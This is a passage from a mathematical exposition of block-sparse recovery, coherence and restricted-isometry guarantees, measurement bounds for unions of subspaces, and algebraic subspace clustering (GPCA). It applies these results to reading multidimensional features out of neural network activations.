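Let $D_0$ contain the active blocks, and let $D_0^\dagger$ be the matrix that computes least-squares coefficients in them. For an inactive block $D[r]$, the matrix $D_0^\dagger D[r]$ contains the coefficients that best approximate $D[r]$ using the active blocks. This matrix has one $d \times d$ piece per active block. Let $\rho_r$ be the sum of each piece's largest singular value. Both algorithms succeed if $\rho_r < 1$ for every inactive block.

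The residual stays in the span of the active blocks as long as the greedy algorithm has chosen only active blocks. The value $\|D[r]^\top r\|_2$ of an inactive block is then at most $\rho_r$ times the largest value among the active blocks, so the algorithm picks an active block next. Least squares leaves the residual perpendicular to the blocks already chosen, so the algorithm never picks a block twice and finishes within $k$ steps.

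For the convex program, suppose that $x'$ is another representation of the same signal. Applying $D_0^\dagger$ to $Dx'$ recovers the true coefficients. Each active block of $x'$ contributes at most its own norm to the result, and each inactive block contributes strictly less, so the true coefficients have a smaller sum of block norms. Eldar and colleagues write this out only for alternative representations with at most $k$ active blocks, but the same inequality works for any alternative.

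It remains to bound $\rho_r$ by coherence. The overlaps between an inactive block and the $k$ active ones add up to at most $kd\mu_B$. The active blocks also overlap with one another, which can magnify the least-squares coefficients. A geometric series bounds the magnification, and the result is

$$\rho_r \leq \frac{kd\mu_B}{1-(d-1)\nu-(k-1)d\mu_B}.$$

The right side is below 1 exactly when the stated condition holds.

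For the three planes with orthonormal axes, $(2k-1) \times 0.707 < 1$ holds for $k = 1$ and fails for $k = 2$. The guarantee therefore covers every signal with one active block, or up to two nonzero coefficients. The test is no stricter than necessary here, because $k = 1$ is also the limit of uniqueness. The corresponding test for single atoms is $(2s-1)\mu < 1$ for $s$ nonzero coefficients. With aligned axes $\mu = 0.707$, and turning the month axes by 45 degrees lowers it to 0.5, the lowest possible value. In both cases the atom test covers only one coefficient, so it excludes most vectors in the month plane.

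The non-perpendicular weekday atoms from before show the effect of sub-coherence. With $\nu = 0.6$ and $\mu_B = 0.447$, the condition for $k = 1$ would require $0.89 < 0.4$, which is false, so the guarantee no longer applies even though the planes are unchanged. Choosing orthonormal axes restores the guarantee.

### When only a few blocks are close together

A single close pair of blocks can ruin $\mu_S$ for an otherwise well-separated dictionary. Elhamifar and Vidal therefore define the cumulative subspace coherence $\zeta_k$. For each block, add up its subspace coherences with the $k$ blocks closest to it, and take the largest total over all blocks. The sum never exceeds $k\mu_S$, and their sharper condition for the contribution-norm program is

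$$\zeta_k + \zeta_{k-1} < 1 .$$

Suppose each block has coherence 0.3 with one partner and at most 0.02 with every other block. Then $(2k-1)\mu_S < 1$ allows only two active blocks. But $\zeta_k$ is at most $0.3 + 0.02(k-1)$, so the cumulative condition allows 11. The difference could matter for neural networks if related features, such as weekdays and months, overlap more than unrelated ones.

Elhamifar and Vidal give an example with four lines in one plane that form two close pairs. If the lines in each pair are an angle $\theta$ apart, $\zeta_3$ is $\cos\theta + \sin\theta$, well below $3\cos\theta$ when $\theta$ is small. The example shows how different the two measures can be, but it gives no new guarantee, because any three lines in a plane are dependent and so no guarantee is possible for $k = 2$.

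The conditions for the coefficient-norm program also depend on the atoms inside each block. When those atoms are independent, the right side of the inequality drops from 1 to $(1-\epsilon)/(1+\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ measures how much a block's atoms distort the lengths of coefficient vectors. Because the conditions are only sufficient, this comparison alone doesn't prove that penalising block contributions works better than penalising coefficients.

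### The gap to the dimension bound

For signals with $n = 4096$ dimensions and blocks of dimension $d = 4$, the bound $n \geq 2kd$ allows unique representations with up to $k = 512$ active blocks, but coherence guarantees hold only for much smaller $k$.

Eldar and colleagues construct the pair of orthonormal bases with the smallest possible block coherence. The first basis consists of the coordinate axes, divided into 1,024 blocks of four. Each block of the second basis uses the discrete Fourier transform to spread its energy evenly over all 1,024 coordinate blocks. The cosine between any block of one basis and any block of the other is $\sqrt{d/n} = 1/32$, so the guarantee holds when $2k - 1 < 32$, which allows $k$ up to 16.

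Part of this gap comes from the dictionary and part from the proof. To separate them we can use the block uncertainty relation that Eldar and colleagues derive. If a nonzero signal uses $A$ blocks in one orthonormal basis and $B$ blocks in another, then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(A+B) \geq \sqrt{AB} \geq \frac{1}{d\mu_B}.$$

So a signal can't be very block-sparse in both bases at once. Here the right side of the relation is 32, and a signal made of 32 equal, evenly spaced blocks reaches it, because it also uses 32 blocks in the Fourier-type basis. Subtracting one representation from the other gives a dependent set of 64 blocks, and the relation rules out any smaller one. The block spark is therefore exactly 64, and representations are unique up to $k = 31$. The algorithms are guaranteed up to $k = 16$, about half that limit. The gap between 31 and 512 comes from the dictionary itself.

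A different dictionary wouldn't help much. Since $D$ has only $n$ rows, the squared entries of $D^\top D$ add up to at least $(Md)^2/n$. With orthonormal blocks this gives

$$\mu_S^2 \geq \frac{Md-n}{n(M-1)} .$$

For 2,048 blocks of dimension four in 4,096 dimensions, $\mu_S$ is at least 1/45.2, so guarantees based on $\mu_S$ cannot extend beyond $k = 23$ for any dictionary of this size. In general, the largest guaranteed $k$ grows like $\sqrt{n/d}$, while the dimension bound grows like $n/d$. Researchers call this the square-root bottleneck.

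Knowing the blocks still helps a lot within these limits. If we treat the pair of bases as a list of single atoms, the standard test guarantees 16 to 32 nonzero coefficients, or four to eight full blocks, depending on the axes chosen inside the blocks of the second basis. The block test guarantees 16 blocks.

Eldar and colleagues also give a condition under which block structure raises the guaranteed threshold for any starting dictionary, after orthonormalising its blocks:

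$$d > \frac{RM}{M-R}, \qquad R = n/d .$$

The right side is always larger than $R$, so the condition requires $d^2 > n$. In 4,096 dimensions, each block would need more than 64 dimensions, and for planes in four or more dimensions the condition never holds. It is therefore of little use for features as small as the weekday plane, though the pair of bases shows that it isn't a necessary condition.

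### What happened in simulations

Eldar and colleagues warn that dividing a random Gaussian matrix into blocks generally does not improve the guarantee satisfactorily, but in their simulations with such matrices, the block methods clearly performed better. One set of dictionaries had 40 rows and 100 blocks of four columns, and another had 80 rows and 20 blocks of eight. They chose the active blocks and their coefficients at random. For each number of active blocks, they ran 1,000 trials of the greedy methods and 200 of the convex ones.

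Block orthogonal matching pursuit recovered the signal much more often than the version that selects single atoms. Minimising the mixed norm also worked better than minimising the usual sum of absolute values. Orthonormalising the blocks helped both block methods slightly, and block orthogonal matching pursuit then did significantly better than mixed-norm minimisation. Eldar and Mishali found the same advantage for the mixed norm using Gaussian matrices with 25 rows and 50 columns, divided into blocks of five, with 500 runs at each sparsity level.

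Elhamifar and Vidal drew 40 random four-dimensional subspaces in 100 dimensions and ran 20,000 trials at each sparsity level. Penalising contributions gave smaller errors than penalising coefficients at every level. Penalising coefficients did much worse beyond three active blocks, while penalising contributions kept working over a wider range. Random subspaces of this size almost certainly include a pair with a cosine above 1/3, in which case $(2k-1)\mu_S < 1$ holds only for one active block. So I think failing the coherence test is rather weak evidence of whether an algorithm will work on typical signals.

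In a face recognition experiment, each of 38 people was a block and each image was reduced to 132 numbers. With only nine training images per person, penalising contributions raised the recognition rate by 5% to 10% over penalising coefficients. The difference narrowed with more training images. This fits the simulations, where extra atoms in each block improved the coefficient version.

### Block restricted isometry

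A less pessimistic test looks at whole sets of blocks at once. Eldar and Mishali define the block restricted isometry constant $\delta_k$ as the smallest number for which

$$(1-\delta_k)\|x\|_2^2 \leq \|Dx\|_2^2 \leq (1+\delta_k)\|x\|_2^2$$

holds for every block $k$-sparse $x$. A small $\delta_k$ means that $D$ nearly preserves the length of every such vector. They prove that if $\delta_{2k} < \sqrt{2}-1 \approx 0.414$, the mixed-norm program recovers every block $k$-sparse vector exactly.

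The restricted isometry constant for blocks can be much smaller than the one for atoms, because it covers fewer combinations of atoms. In Eldar and Mishali's six-column matrix, the constant is 0.289 for one block of two atoms and 0.866 for any two atoms. The lower inequality fails for any four atoms with every constant below 1, but holds for two blocks with 0.966. The upper inequality for two blocks needs a constant of about 1.09.

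The theorem also covers noisy measurements and signals that are only approximately block-sparse. If the noise has length at most $\varepsilon$, the program must allow $Dx$ to differ from $y$ by up to $\varepsilon$. When $\delta_{2k} = 0.2$, the error in the recovered coefficients is then at most $8.5\,\varepsilon$ plus $3.1/\sqrt{k}$ times the sum of the norms of all but the $k$ largest blocks.

For one active block, this test is stricter than the coherence test. With orthonormal axes, $\delta_2$ equals $\mu_S$, so the theorem requires $\mu_S < 0.414$, while the coherence condition requires only $\mu_S < 1$. The three planes fail this test although they pass the coherence test. Restricted isometry has the advantage when many blocks are active in a large random dictionary. Eldar and Mishali show that Gaussian matrices have small block constants with high probability, and that they are more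 likely to have small block constants than small ordinary constants.

Computing restricted isometry constants is NP-hard in general, so it is hard to confirm that a given dictionary passes the test. For orthonormal blocks, coherence gives the upper bound $\delta_{2k} \leq (2k-1)\mu_S$, but the guarantees derived from this bound are much weaker than those coherence gives directly. For the pair of bases in 4,096 dimensions, the bound guarantees recovery only up to $k = 7$, compared with $k = 16$ from the direct argument.

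Huang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *The block mutual coherence property condition for signal recovery*, analyze noisy recovery directly in terms of coherence. They subtract a multiple of $\|x\|_2$ from the sum of block norms and prove that the error is at most a constant times the noise level if $\mu_B < 1/(3kd)$. Their proof needs orthonormal blocks, although they don't state this. In the same pair of bases, the condition allows $k = 10$.

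### Guarantees for most sets of blocks

All the guarantees so far must hold for the worst possible set of active blocks. In *Conditioning of Random Block Subdictionaries with Applications to Block-Sparse Recovery and Regression*, Bajwa, Duarte and Calderbank (2013) instead analyze what holds for most sets. Their results depend mainly on two easily computed quantities.

The first is the spectral norm $\|D\|$, the largest factor by which $D$ stretches any coefficient vector. With unit-length atoms, $\|D\|^2$ is at least $Md/n$, with equality when the atoms spread evenly over the space. It grows when many atoms are correlated with a common direction, even if no two are nearly parallel. For example, 1,000 atoms with pairwise inner products of 0.1 have a coherence of 0.1 but a squared spectral norm of about 101.

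The other quantity is the quadratic-mean block coherence $\bar\mu$. Each block $\ell$ has a root mean square of $\sigma_{\max}(D[\ell]^\top D[r])$ over all the other blocks $r$, and $\bar\mu$ is the largest of these values. One close pair of blocks hardly changes $\bar\mu$ if there are many blocks.

Their recovery theorem makes three assumptions about the signals:

- Every set of $k$ blocks is equally likely to be active.
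- Each nonzero coefficient is equally likely to be positive or negative.
- The directions of the active blocks' coefficient vectors are independent of one another.

Coefficients within a block may depend on each other in any way that respects the equal chance of either sign. The theorem then promises that the mixed-norm program succeeds with probability at least $1 - 6(Md)^{-4\log 2}$ if

$$k \leq \min\left\{\frac{c}{\bar\mu^2\, d \log(Md)},\ \frac{c'M}{\|D\|^2\log(Md)}\right\}.$$

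Here $c$ and $c'$ are positive constants. The worst-case coherence must still be low enough that $d\mu_B$ is below a constant divided by $\sqrt{d}\log(Md)$, and each block must be reasonably close to orthonormal. Once a dictionary meets these requirements, lowering its worst-case coherence further doesn't raise the bound on $k$.

For the pair of bases in 4,096 dimensions, $\|D\|^2 = 2$ and $\bar\mu^2 = 1/2047$, so the two limits are about $57c$ and $114c'$. For a fixed block size, both limits grow like $n/\log n$ as the space gets larger, which avoids the square-root bottleneck.

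The theorem describes growth rates, though, and its constants are poor. The proof that most sets of blocks are well conditioned requires $48\,d\mu_B\log(Md)$ to be below 1/4, but for this pair of bases it is about 13.5. So the argument as written gives no guarantee in 4,096 dimensions, where the worst-case test gives 16.

For this reason, their experiments probably matter more than the constants. Bajwa and colleagues used dictionaries with 858 rows and 500 blocks of ten columns. They generated 2,000 random matrices, stretched their singular values to raise the spectral norm, and tested selected dictionaries on 1,000 signals at each sparsity level. Among dictionaries with atom coherence near 0.2, recovery failed at smaller $k$ as the spectral norm rose from 3.4 to 13.2. At a fixed spectral norm, changing the atom coherence, for example from 0.12 to 0.20, made no significant difference.

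*Average Case Analysis of High-Dimensional Block-Sparse Recovery and Regression for Arbitrary Designs* (Bajwa, Duarte and Calderbank, 2014), a shorter version of the work, concludes that the spectral norm limits performance, rather than the coherence of columns or blocks. The experiments support this for columns but don't settle it for blocks, because the stretching that raised the spectral norm from 3.4 to 13.2 also raised the largest overlap between blocks from 0.30 to 0.85 and $\bar\mu$ from 0.20 to 0.56. Any of the three could explain the worse recovery.

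The assumptions about the signals are also doubtful for language. Weekdays and months presumably occur together more often than two features picked at random, so some sets of blocks are much more likely than others. If the likely sets contain the blocks that overlap most, a guarantee that holds for most sets may not apply to most sentences.

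## How many measurements a union of subspaces needs

The uniqueness theorem for blocks is a special case of a more general result about compressed signals. Suppose a signal $s$ with $N$ coordinates lies in one of the subspaces $S_1, S_2, \dots$, and we see only the $n$ measurements $y = \Phi s$, where $\Phi$ is a known $n \times N$ matrix and $n$ is usually much smaller than $N$. How large must $n$ be for $y$ to determine $s$?

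A union can contain infinitely many subspaces, so they don't have to be sums of blocks from a finite list. *Sampling Signals from a Union of Subspaces* (Lu and Do, 2008) gives the example of a radar signal made of several copies of a known pulse with unknown delays and strengths, where each choice of delays defines one subspace.

### Sums of two subspaces

Lu and Do's condition is that $\Phi$ is one-to-one on the union exactly when it sends no nonzero vector in any sum $S_i + S_j$ to zero. The proof uses differences, as it did for blocks: when $s$ varies over $S_i$ and $s'$ over $S_j$, the difference $s - s'$ runs through all of $S_i + S_j$. (The case $i = j$ covers two signals from the same subspace.)

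A linear map that loses nothing on an $r$-dimensional subspace needs at least $r$ outputs, so

$$n \geq \max_{i,j}\ \dim(S_i + S_j).$$

If each subspace is a sum of $k$ blocks, then $S_i + S_j$ involves at most $2k$ blocks. This recovers the null-space condition and, if the blocks are independent, the bound $n \geq 2kd$.

When the subspaces overlap, the minimum number of measurements can be less than twice their dimension. For example, functions on the interval from 0 to 1 that consist of two straight pieces with a jump at a fixed location form a four-dimensional subspace, because the slope and height of each piece are free. Adding a function that jumps at 0.3 to one that jumps at 0.6 gives a function with three straight pieces, so the sum of the two subspaces has dimension six rather than eight. The dimension is two lower because both subspaces contain the functions that are a single straight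 line throughout, and these form a two-dimensional subspace.

Six measurements are therefore necessary, one more than the number of parameters that specify such a function (two slopes, two heights and the jump location). Lu and Do treat the general case of $K$ polynomial pieces with $q$ coefficients each, where the minimum is $(2K-1)q$.

The same arithmetic applies to features. If every activation contained a weekday and exactly one other feature from a list of planes, any two possible subspaces would share the weekday plane. If the planes were independent, the minimum would be six measurements instead of eight.

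### Almost every map and almost every signal

*Sampling Theorems for Signals from the Union of Finite-Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Blumensath and Davies, 2008) proves that almost every linear map $\Phi$ is one-to-one on a finite union once $n$ reaches the lower bound, the largest dimension of a sum of two subspaces. A matrix with random Gaussian entries therefore works with probability one. Lu and Do had shown only that one-to-one maps exist arbitrarily close to any given map, but their result also covers countably infinite unions.

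The published proof is long, but determinants give a shorter one. Let $B$ be a matrix whose $r$ columns form a basis of $S_i + S_j$. The map $\Phi$ fails to be one-to-one on this sum only if every $r \times r$ determinant inside $\Phi B$ is zero. These determinants are polynomials in the entries of $\Phi$, and they aren't all identically zero when $n \geq r$, so a random $\Phi$ fails with probability zero. There are finitely many pairs of subspaces, so the probability of failing on any of them is also zero, however many subspaces there are. For example, two measurements are enough to tell apart three lines in space, and also enough for a million lines.

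Even fewer measurements are enough if a few ambiguous signals are acceptable. Blumensath and Davies show that almost all maps are one-to-one on almost all signals when $n$ exceeds the dimension of the largest subspace. For example, two planes in four dimensions can meet only at the origin. If they are compressed to three dimensions, their images are two planes that must share a line. A measurement on that line could have come from either plane, but any other measurement could have come from only one.

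This second theorem assumes that no lower-dimensional subset of a subspace has positive probability. The weekday circle violates this assumption. A curved feature may need fewer measurements than the plane containing it. Blumensath and Davies build on Sauer, Yorke and Casdagli's theorem that almost every smooth map is one-to-one on a compact set of dimension $D$ if $n > 2D$. Sums of up to 20 circles form a set of dimension 20, so 41 measurements are enough, whereas the planes containing the circles would need 80.

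### Why a one-to-one map can still be useless

Consider two perpendicular lines in space, one along $a = (1, 0, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and the other along $b = (1, 0, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, and the map

$$\Phi = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The map sends $a$ to $(0.707, 0.007)$ and $b$ to $(0.707, -0.007)$. The images lie on different lines, so the map is one-to-one on the union. But $a$ and $b$ are 1.41 apart and their measurements are only 0.014 apart, so an error of 0.007 can make them indistinguishable.

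Lu and Do measure this with constants like the earlier $C_1$ and $C_2$, but for distances between signals instead of coefficients. They are the largest $\alpha$ and the smallest $\beta$ for which

$$\alpha\|s-s'\|^2 \leq \|\Phi s-\Phi s'\|^2 \leq \beta\|s-s'\|^2$$

holds for all signals in the union. To compute them, put an orthonormal basis of each $S_i + S_j$ into a matrix $B$. Then $\alpha$ is the smallest squared singular value of any $\Phi B$, and $\beta$ is the largest. In the example, $\alpha = 0.0001$ and $\beta = 1$. The ratio $\beta/\alpha$ is the useful measure of stability, because multiplying $\Phi$ by a number changes both constants but not their ratio.

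The constant $\alpha$ limits how much noise can affect the recovered signal. Suppose $y$ contains an error of length $\varepsilon$ and we choose the signal in the union whose measurements fit $y$ best. Its measurements are within $\varepsilon$ of $y$, so they are within $2\varepsilon$ of the true ones, and the recovered signal is within $2\varepsilon/\sqrt{\alpha}$ of the true signal. In the example, this bound is $200\,\varepsilon$. With infinitely many subspaces, even a one-to-one map can have $\alpha = 0$.

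### The logarithm of the number of subspaces

Stability is where the number of subspaces starts to matter. Blumensath and Davies show that a random Gaussian matrix, suitably scaled, preserves the squared lengths of all vectors in $L$ subspaces of dimension $r$ to within a factor of $1 \pm \delta$, with probability at least $1 - e^{-t}$, if

$$n \geq \frac{C}{\delta^2}\left(\ln(2L) + r\ln\frac{12}{\delta} + t\right)$$

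for some constant $C$. They print $\delta$ instead of $\delta^2$ in the first fraction, and Eldar and Mishali repeat this, but it can't be right for small $\delta$. The squared length of a randomly measured vector typically fluctuates by a fraction of about $\sqrt{2/n}$, so keeping it within $\delta$ takes on the order of $1/\delta^2$ measurements. The dependence on $L$ isn't affected.

The logarithm comes from adding up failure probabilities. For one subspace, the chance that the matrix distorts some length too much falls exponentially with $n$. With $L$ subspaces, the total chance is at most $L$ times larger, which increasing $n$ by a multiple of $\ln L$ offsets. Applying the bound to the sums of pairs of subspaces gives $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

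Blumensath and Davies also prove that some logarithmic growth is unavoidable. Choose one unit vector from each subspace so that all of them are at least $\Delta$ apart. A stable map must keep their images apart inside a ball of limited size, and an $n$-dimensional ball has room for only so many separated points. This gives

$$n \geq \frac{\ln L}{\ln\bigl(4\sqrt{\beta/\alpha}\,/\Delta\bigr)} .$$

So if $\Delta$ and the stability ratio stay fixed while the number of subspaces grows, $n$ has to grow too.

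Now take $M = 10{,}000$ blocks of dimension $d = 3$, with at most $k = 20$ active. The signal $s$ has 30,000 coordinates, of which at most 60 are nonzero, and there are about $4 \times 10^{61}$ possible sets of active blocks. Differences of two signals involve up to 40 blocks. A bound on the singular values of Gaussian matrices, which Eldar and Mishali use, gives better constants than the formula above. Applied to every set of 40 blocks, it shows that the map shrinks no difference to less than roughly

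$$1 - \frac{\sqrt{120} + \sqrt{2\ln\binom{10000}{40}}}{\sqrt{n}} \approx 1 - \frac{33.7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

times its length. With 4,600 measurements, the map keeps every difference between half and one and a half times its original length, with probability above 99%.

| What the measurements must achieve | Number of measurements |
|---|---|
| Recover $s$ when the active blocks are known | 60 |
| Determine almost every $s$ | 61 |
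| Determine every $s$ | 120 |
| Keep all distances within a factor of 0.5 to 1.5 | about 4,600 suffice |

The first three numbers are exact minimums or attainable counts for almost every map, but 4,600 is only an upper bound on the number of measurements needed for stability. The packing argument gives a lower bound of only 40, which is less than the 120 that uniqueness requires. However, random maps with 120 rows are very unstable. For a single set of 40 blocks, such a map typically shrinks some difference by a factor of about 200, and there are around $10^{112}$ sets.

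With a million blocks instead of 10,000, uniqueness still takes 120 measurements, and the number sufficient for stability rises only from 4,600 to about 6,700. Ignoring the grouping, so that any 60 of the 30,000 coordinates could be nonzero, would raise it more, from 4,600 to about 10,300 by the same calculation.

Restrictions on which blocks can occur together reduce the number further. Blumensath and Davies study a common model for images, in which the active coefficients form a connected part of a binary tree, including its root. If the 20 active blocks had to form such a subtree, there would be at most 6.6 billion possible sets, however large $M$ is, and about 1,750 measurements would suffice.

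### From structured unions to blocks

The calculation above assumed that each block has its own coordinates of $s$. Eldar and Mishali also cover signals that are sums of vectors from $k$ of $M$ known subspaces in any position. Put a basis of each subspace into the columns of a matrix $A$. Then $s = Ax$ for some block $k$-sparse vector $x$, and the measurements are

$$y = \Phi s = \Phi A x = Dx, \qquad D = \Phi A .$$

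One can therefore use the block methods to find $x$ from $y$ and then compute $s = Ax$.

They treat $s$ and $x$ as interchangeable, which is valid only if $s$ has a single block-sparse representation in $A$. With the weekday, month and colour planes, we could measure all four coordinates of the Monday-and-April signal exactly and still not know which two planes it came from. Lu and Do's condition guarantees only that the measurements determine the signal. To determine the active blocks as well, we need the null-space condition on $D$, which holds exactly when $\Phi$ is one-to-one on the union and representations in $A$ are unique. Reconstructing a radio signal may require only the first guarantee, but claims about features require both.

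### Recovery by repeated projection

For unions without block structure, Blumensath (2009), in *Sampling and reconstructing signals from a union of linear subspaces*, analyses a simple algorithm. It starts from $s_0 = 0$ and repeats

$$s_{t+1} = P\bigl(s_t + \mu\,\Phi^\top(y - \Phi s_t)\bigr).$$

The expression in brackets moves the current guess in the direction that most quickly reduces the mismatch with $y$, with step size $\mu$. This usually takes the guess out of the union, and $P$ then replaces it with the nearest point in the union.

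The algorithm provably works if $\beta \leq 1/\mu < 1.5\,\alpha$. For example, if $\alpha = 0.9$, $\beta = 1.1$ and $1/\mu = 1.1$, the bound on the distance to the true signal shrinks by a third at every step when there is no noise. With noise, the final error for the same values is at most about 2.8 times the noise level, compared with 2.1 times for an exhaustive search over all the subspaces. The theorem also covers signals that lie only near the union, and infinite unions such as the set of all matrices of a given low rank.

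There are two obstacles to using this for features. The first is that $P$ may be hard to compute. If each block has its own coordinates, we just keep the $k$ blocks with the largest norms and set the rest to zero. But if the subspaces overlap or lie close together, finding the nearest sum of $k$ blocks can be as hard as the original recovery problem.

The condition $\beta < 1.5\,\alpha$ is also very strict. For the 10,000 blocks above, the Gaussian bound guarantees it only with more than 110,000 measurements, although the signal has 30,000 coordinates. This probably reflects how conservative worst-case bounds are more than how the algorithm behaves on typical signals.

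### Activations as compressed measurements

*Math for AI safety* (2026) applies this setup to neural networks. The features active on an input form a long sparse vector $s$, which the network stores in its activation space as $y = \Phi s$. Reading out the features means recovering $s$ from $y$. The columns of $\Phi$ are the feature directions, so $\Phi$ is the dictionary from the earlier sections. With multidimensional features, each feature has a block of $d$ coordinates in $s$, so recovering $s$ also shows which features are active and what each contributes.

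*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) counts the possible patterns of active features, and its stability bound depends on the logarithm of this count. For 10,000 three-dimensional features with 20 active, a random dictionary in 4,096 dimensions would preserve at least about 0.47 of the length of every difference between two such combinations. In 768 dimensions the bound guarantees nothing, even though uniqueness needs only 120 dimensions, less than a sixth as many.

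However, this reading depends on several assumptions. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) states a version for single directions, in which every activation equals a well-behaved matrix times a vector with a limited number of nonzero entries, all positive. The requirement that entries be positive must be dropped for blocks, because the coordinates of a weekday on its circle take both signs. Exact equality is also a strong assumption, since it excludes noise and any part of the activation that no feature explains.

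A network may not be able to use all the information that can be recovered from its activations. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate the claim that activations are linear combinations of features from the claim that a linear readout can recover each feature. For $m$ one-dimensional features with $k$ active, a number of neurons proportional to $k\log(m/k)$ is enough for a nonlinear decoder, but a linear decoder needs more. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) therefore counts the features that can be read back per dimension only after fixing the class of decoder, the distribution of feature values and the permitted error.

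Training doesn't choose feature directions at random, so the guarantees for Gaussian matrices don't directly apply. A trained dictionary could be better than a random one if training separates features that occur together, or worse if related features share directions.

The biggest difference from engineering is that $\Phi$ is unknown. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) notes that the true map from features to neurons is unavailable in real networks, whereas all the measurement counts above assume a known $\Phi$. For any invertible matrix $T$, the dictionary $\Phi T$ with feature vectors $T^{-1}s$ produces the same activations as $\Phi$ with $s$. Only the requirement that $T^{-1}s$ be block-sparse for all the data limits the choice of $T$.

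## Recovering subspaces from the polynomials that vanish on them

Suppose now that we don't know the subspaces and have only unlabeled data points, each lying in one of $M$ subspaces. We could fit the subspaces if we knew which points belonged together, and we could group the points if we knew the subspaces. Methods that alternate between the two from a random start often settle on a wrong answer. *Generalized Principal Component Analysis (GPCA)* (Vidal, Ma and Sastry, 2012; first published in 2005) avoids this circularity by using polynomials that are each zero on all the subspaces.

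### Lifting, fitting and differentiating

Their introductory example has a plane, $z = 0$, and a line, $x = y = 0$, in three dimensions. A point lies in one or the other exactly when $xz = 0$ and $yz = 0$. Both equations hold for every data point, whichever subspace it came from, so we can look for them without sorting the data. The method has four steps:

1. **Lift.** Replace each point by the list of all its monomials of degree $M$. Here $M = 2$, and $(x, y, z)$ becomes $(x^2, xy, xz, y^2, yz, z^2)$.
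2. **Fit.** A polynomial of degree $M$ (with all terms of that degree) is a weighted sum of these monomials. Requiring it to be zero at every data point gives linear equations for the weights, which standard software solves.
3. **Differentiate.** At a data point, compute the gradient of each polynomial found, i.e. the vector of its partial derivatives. These gradients are perpendicular to the subspace that contains the point.
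4. **Group.** Put points with the same subspace together.

In the example, the fit returns $xz$ and $yz$ (or two combinations of them), whose gradients are $(z, 0, x)$ and $(0, z, y)$. At $(1, 2, 0)$ these are $(0,0,1)$ and $(0,0,2)$. Both lie along the $z$-axis, so the point's subspace is the plane perpendicular to it, $z = 0$. At $(0,0,3)$ the gradients are $(3,0,0)$ and $(0,3,0)$, so the point's subspace is the line perpendicular to both, $x = y = 0$. The number of independent gradients at a point determines the dimension of its subspace, so we didn't have to specify the dimensions in advance.

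In the last step, Vidal and colleagues choose one point, compute its subspace, and remove that subspace from the polynomials by division. Dividing $xz$ and $yz$ by $z$ leaves $x$ and $y$, which vanish only on the line, so the next point must come from the line. Once they have all the subspaces, they assign each data point to the nearest one. With noisy data, they choose the point that seems closest to a subspace. Their distance formula contains a spurious factor of $M$ (for the point $(1, 2, 0.1)$ it gives about 0.2 instead of 0.1), but the factor doesn't change which point they choose.

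### When the data determine the subspaces

A finite union of subspaces determines the subspaces in it, provided none contains another. Suppose two such lists of subspaces have the same union. Then the subspaces on the second list cover each subspace $S$ on the first. Finitely many proper subspaces of $S$ can't cover $S$, so $S$ lies inside a single subspace $T$ on the second list. By the same argument, $T$ lies inside some subspace $S'$ on the first list. Since $S'$ contains $S$ and no subspace on the list contains another, $S' = S$, and so $S = T$.

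It remains to get from a finite set of points to the union. The identifiability theorem needs three conditions:

- We know the number of subspaces, or at least an upper bound $m$.
- No subspace contains another.
- The points are in general position, meaning that every polynomial of degree $m$ that vanishes at all of them also vanishes on all the subspaces.

Then, at any data point that lies in only one subspace, the gradients of the vanishing polynomials span exactly the directions perpendicular to that subspace. General position also guarantees that every subspace contains at least one such point. Vidal and colleagues state the result for a known number of subspaces. In *Filtrated Algebraic Subspace Clustering*, Tsakiris and Vidal (2015) also state it for a known upper bound on that number.

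To prove this, let $s$ lie in $S$ and in no other subspace. A vanishing polynomial is zero throughout $S$, so its gradient at $s$ is perpendicular to $S$. Conversely, let $b$ be any vector perpendicular to $S$. For each other subspace, there is a linear function that is zero on it but not at $s$. We multiply these functions by $b^\top x$ and, if the degree is still below $m$, by further factors that are nonzero at $s$. The product vanishes on the union, and its gradient at $s$ is a nonzero multiple of $b$.

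Tsakiris and Vidal also assume that the subspaces are transversal, which means that every intersection is as small as the dimensions allow. The argument above doesn't use this assumption, so the theorem still holds when features share directions.

The theorem identifies the smallest union of subspaces that fits the data. For example, data on two lines and a separate plane in three dimensions also fit a union of two planes, because some plane contains both lines. With $m = 3$, the method returns the two lines rather than the plane containing them. In general, any union of at most $m$ subspaces that contains the data must also contain the true union.

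For planes, general position is easy to check. If a polynomial of degree $m$ vanishes on more than $m$ lines through the origin in a plane, it vanishes on the whole plane. So $m + 1$ points from each plane are enough if no two lie on the same line through the origin. This gives four points per plane for the weekday, month and colour planes, as in the counting argument at the start, and 1,001 points per plane for 1,000 planes.

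If weekday activations took only seven exact values, they would supply seven directions, which is enough to recover the plane if $m \leq 6$. With a larger bound, a polynomial could vanish on the seven lines through the days without vanishing on the plane, and the method might return seven lines. Real activations vary with context, but the problem remains if they vary mostly in length.

A feature's plane may also miss the origin, for instance if a constant vector is added to the circle of weekdays. The usual remedy is to append a coordinate of 1 to every data point. A shifted subspace of dimension $d$ then lies in a linear subspace of dimension $d + 1$. Tsakiris and Vidal (2015) prove in *Algebraic Clustering of Affine Subspaces* that this step preserves general position and transversality, so the algebraic method remains correct.

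### Counting the vanishing polynomials

The vanishing ideal of a set is the collection of all polynomials that are zero on it. Its Hilbert function $h(\ell)$ counts the linearly independent ones of degree $\ell$. We can compute it from data in general position by subtracting the rank of the matrix of lifted points from the number of monomials. It distinguishes the two descriptions in the last example:

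| Degree | Monomials | $h$ for a plane and two lines | $h$ for two planes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 15 | 8 | 6 |

The counts differ at degree 3 but agree at degree 2, because the only quadratic polynomial that vanishes on the plane and the lines is the one that vanishes on the two planes.

Derksen, in *Hilbert series of subspace arrangements*, gives a formula for transversal subspaces. Let $c_S$ be the sum of the codimensions ($n$ minus the dimension) of the subspaces in a set $S$. Then for every degree $\ell \geq M$,

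$$h(\ell) = \sum_{S:\ c_S < n} (-1)^{|S|}\binom{\ell + n - 1 - c_S}{n - 1 - c_S},$$

where the sum includes the empty set. For the plane $z = 0$ and the line $x = y = 0$, the formula gives $6 - 3 - 1 = 2$ at degree 2, the two polynomials found earlier.

The calculation also runs backwards. In three dimensions, $a$ planes and $b$ lines in transversal position give

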